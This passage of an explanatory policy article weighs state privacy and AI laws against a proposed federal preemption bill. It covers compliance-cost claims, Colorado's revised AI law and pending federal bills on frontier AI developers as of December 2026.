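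By mid-2026, only a little over 20 states had such privacy laws, and most were similar. The Chamber itself stresses this. Crenshaw's letter describes a "Consensus Privacy Approach" that 20 states have enacted, and Watts said Kentucky deliberately aligned its law with those of Virginia, Indiana and Tennessee. The similarity is a good argument that the federal bill is moderate, but it also suggests that the patchwork costs much less than 50 unrelated laws would. The $200 billion estimate is for privacy laws and predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of the cost of state AI laws.

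Watts also warned that an online retailer in Bowling Green, Kentucky, who expanded into California might face more than $16,000 a year in costs from one rulemaking. That figure comes from California's economic assessment of a package that covers cybersecurity audits and risk assessments as well as automated decisions. The retailer would face these costs only if her business met one of California's three tests, and it probably wouldn't with $2 million in sales and 3,000 California customers.

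### The case for state laws

Supporters of state laws argue that states act when Congress doesn't. The Chamber says it has asked for a national privacy law for more than a decade. In that time, more than 20 states have passed privacy laws, but Congress hasn't. AI has followed a similar course. Durbin pointed to a federal success, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. But Congress has passed nothing comparable on AI in hiring or lending.

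They also fear that a weak federal law would remove protections people already have. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote that the SECURE Data Act would take away rights now held by more than 100 million Americans, TechInformed reported. The agency wants Congress to set "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. According to EPIC, twelve states make companies honor a browser or device setting that opts a person out of data sales and targeted advertising everywhere at once, but the federal bill would not. It would give the commerce secretary three years to study whether such a requirement is feasible.

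The Chamber answers that the bill would also add protections. The bill would create a nationwide right to opt out of profiling and targeted advertising, which some states lack, along with a registry of data brokers and a consent requirement for data on children under 16. People in states without a privacy law would gain rights, but many Californians would lose some. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid those losses, but firms would still face the differing state laws that the Chamber wants to end.

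Colorado's experience is another argument for leaving AI rules to the states for now. Its legislature passed a law that businesses found unworkable, then replaced it two years later with a simpler one that both parties supported. Congress rarely corrects itself that fast, and if it had copied Colorado's 2024 law nationwide, small firms everywhere might still be preparing impact assessments. The weakness of this argument is that companies had to keep track of two years of changes to a law that never took effect.

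### Federal preemption in December 2026

No federal law generally preempts state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to strip a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The main AI bills before Congress in late 2026 cover frontier developers, the few companies that build the most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from them (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Its sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the publication Transformer described two more proposals. The MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion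 draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws.

These bills would have little effect on a small firm that uses AI. They might delay a new model or make it more expensive, but the landscaping company would not have to arrange an audit or file a report. Even if Congress preempted every state law on frontier developers, the company would still have to send the rejection letters Colorado requires, because state rules on hiring, lending and housing would stay in force. To relieve small users of those rules, Congress would have to preempt them specifically and decide whether a rejected job applicant should have any right to an explanation.
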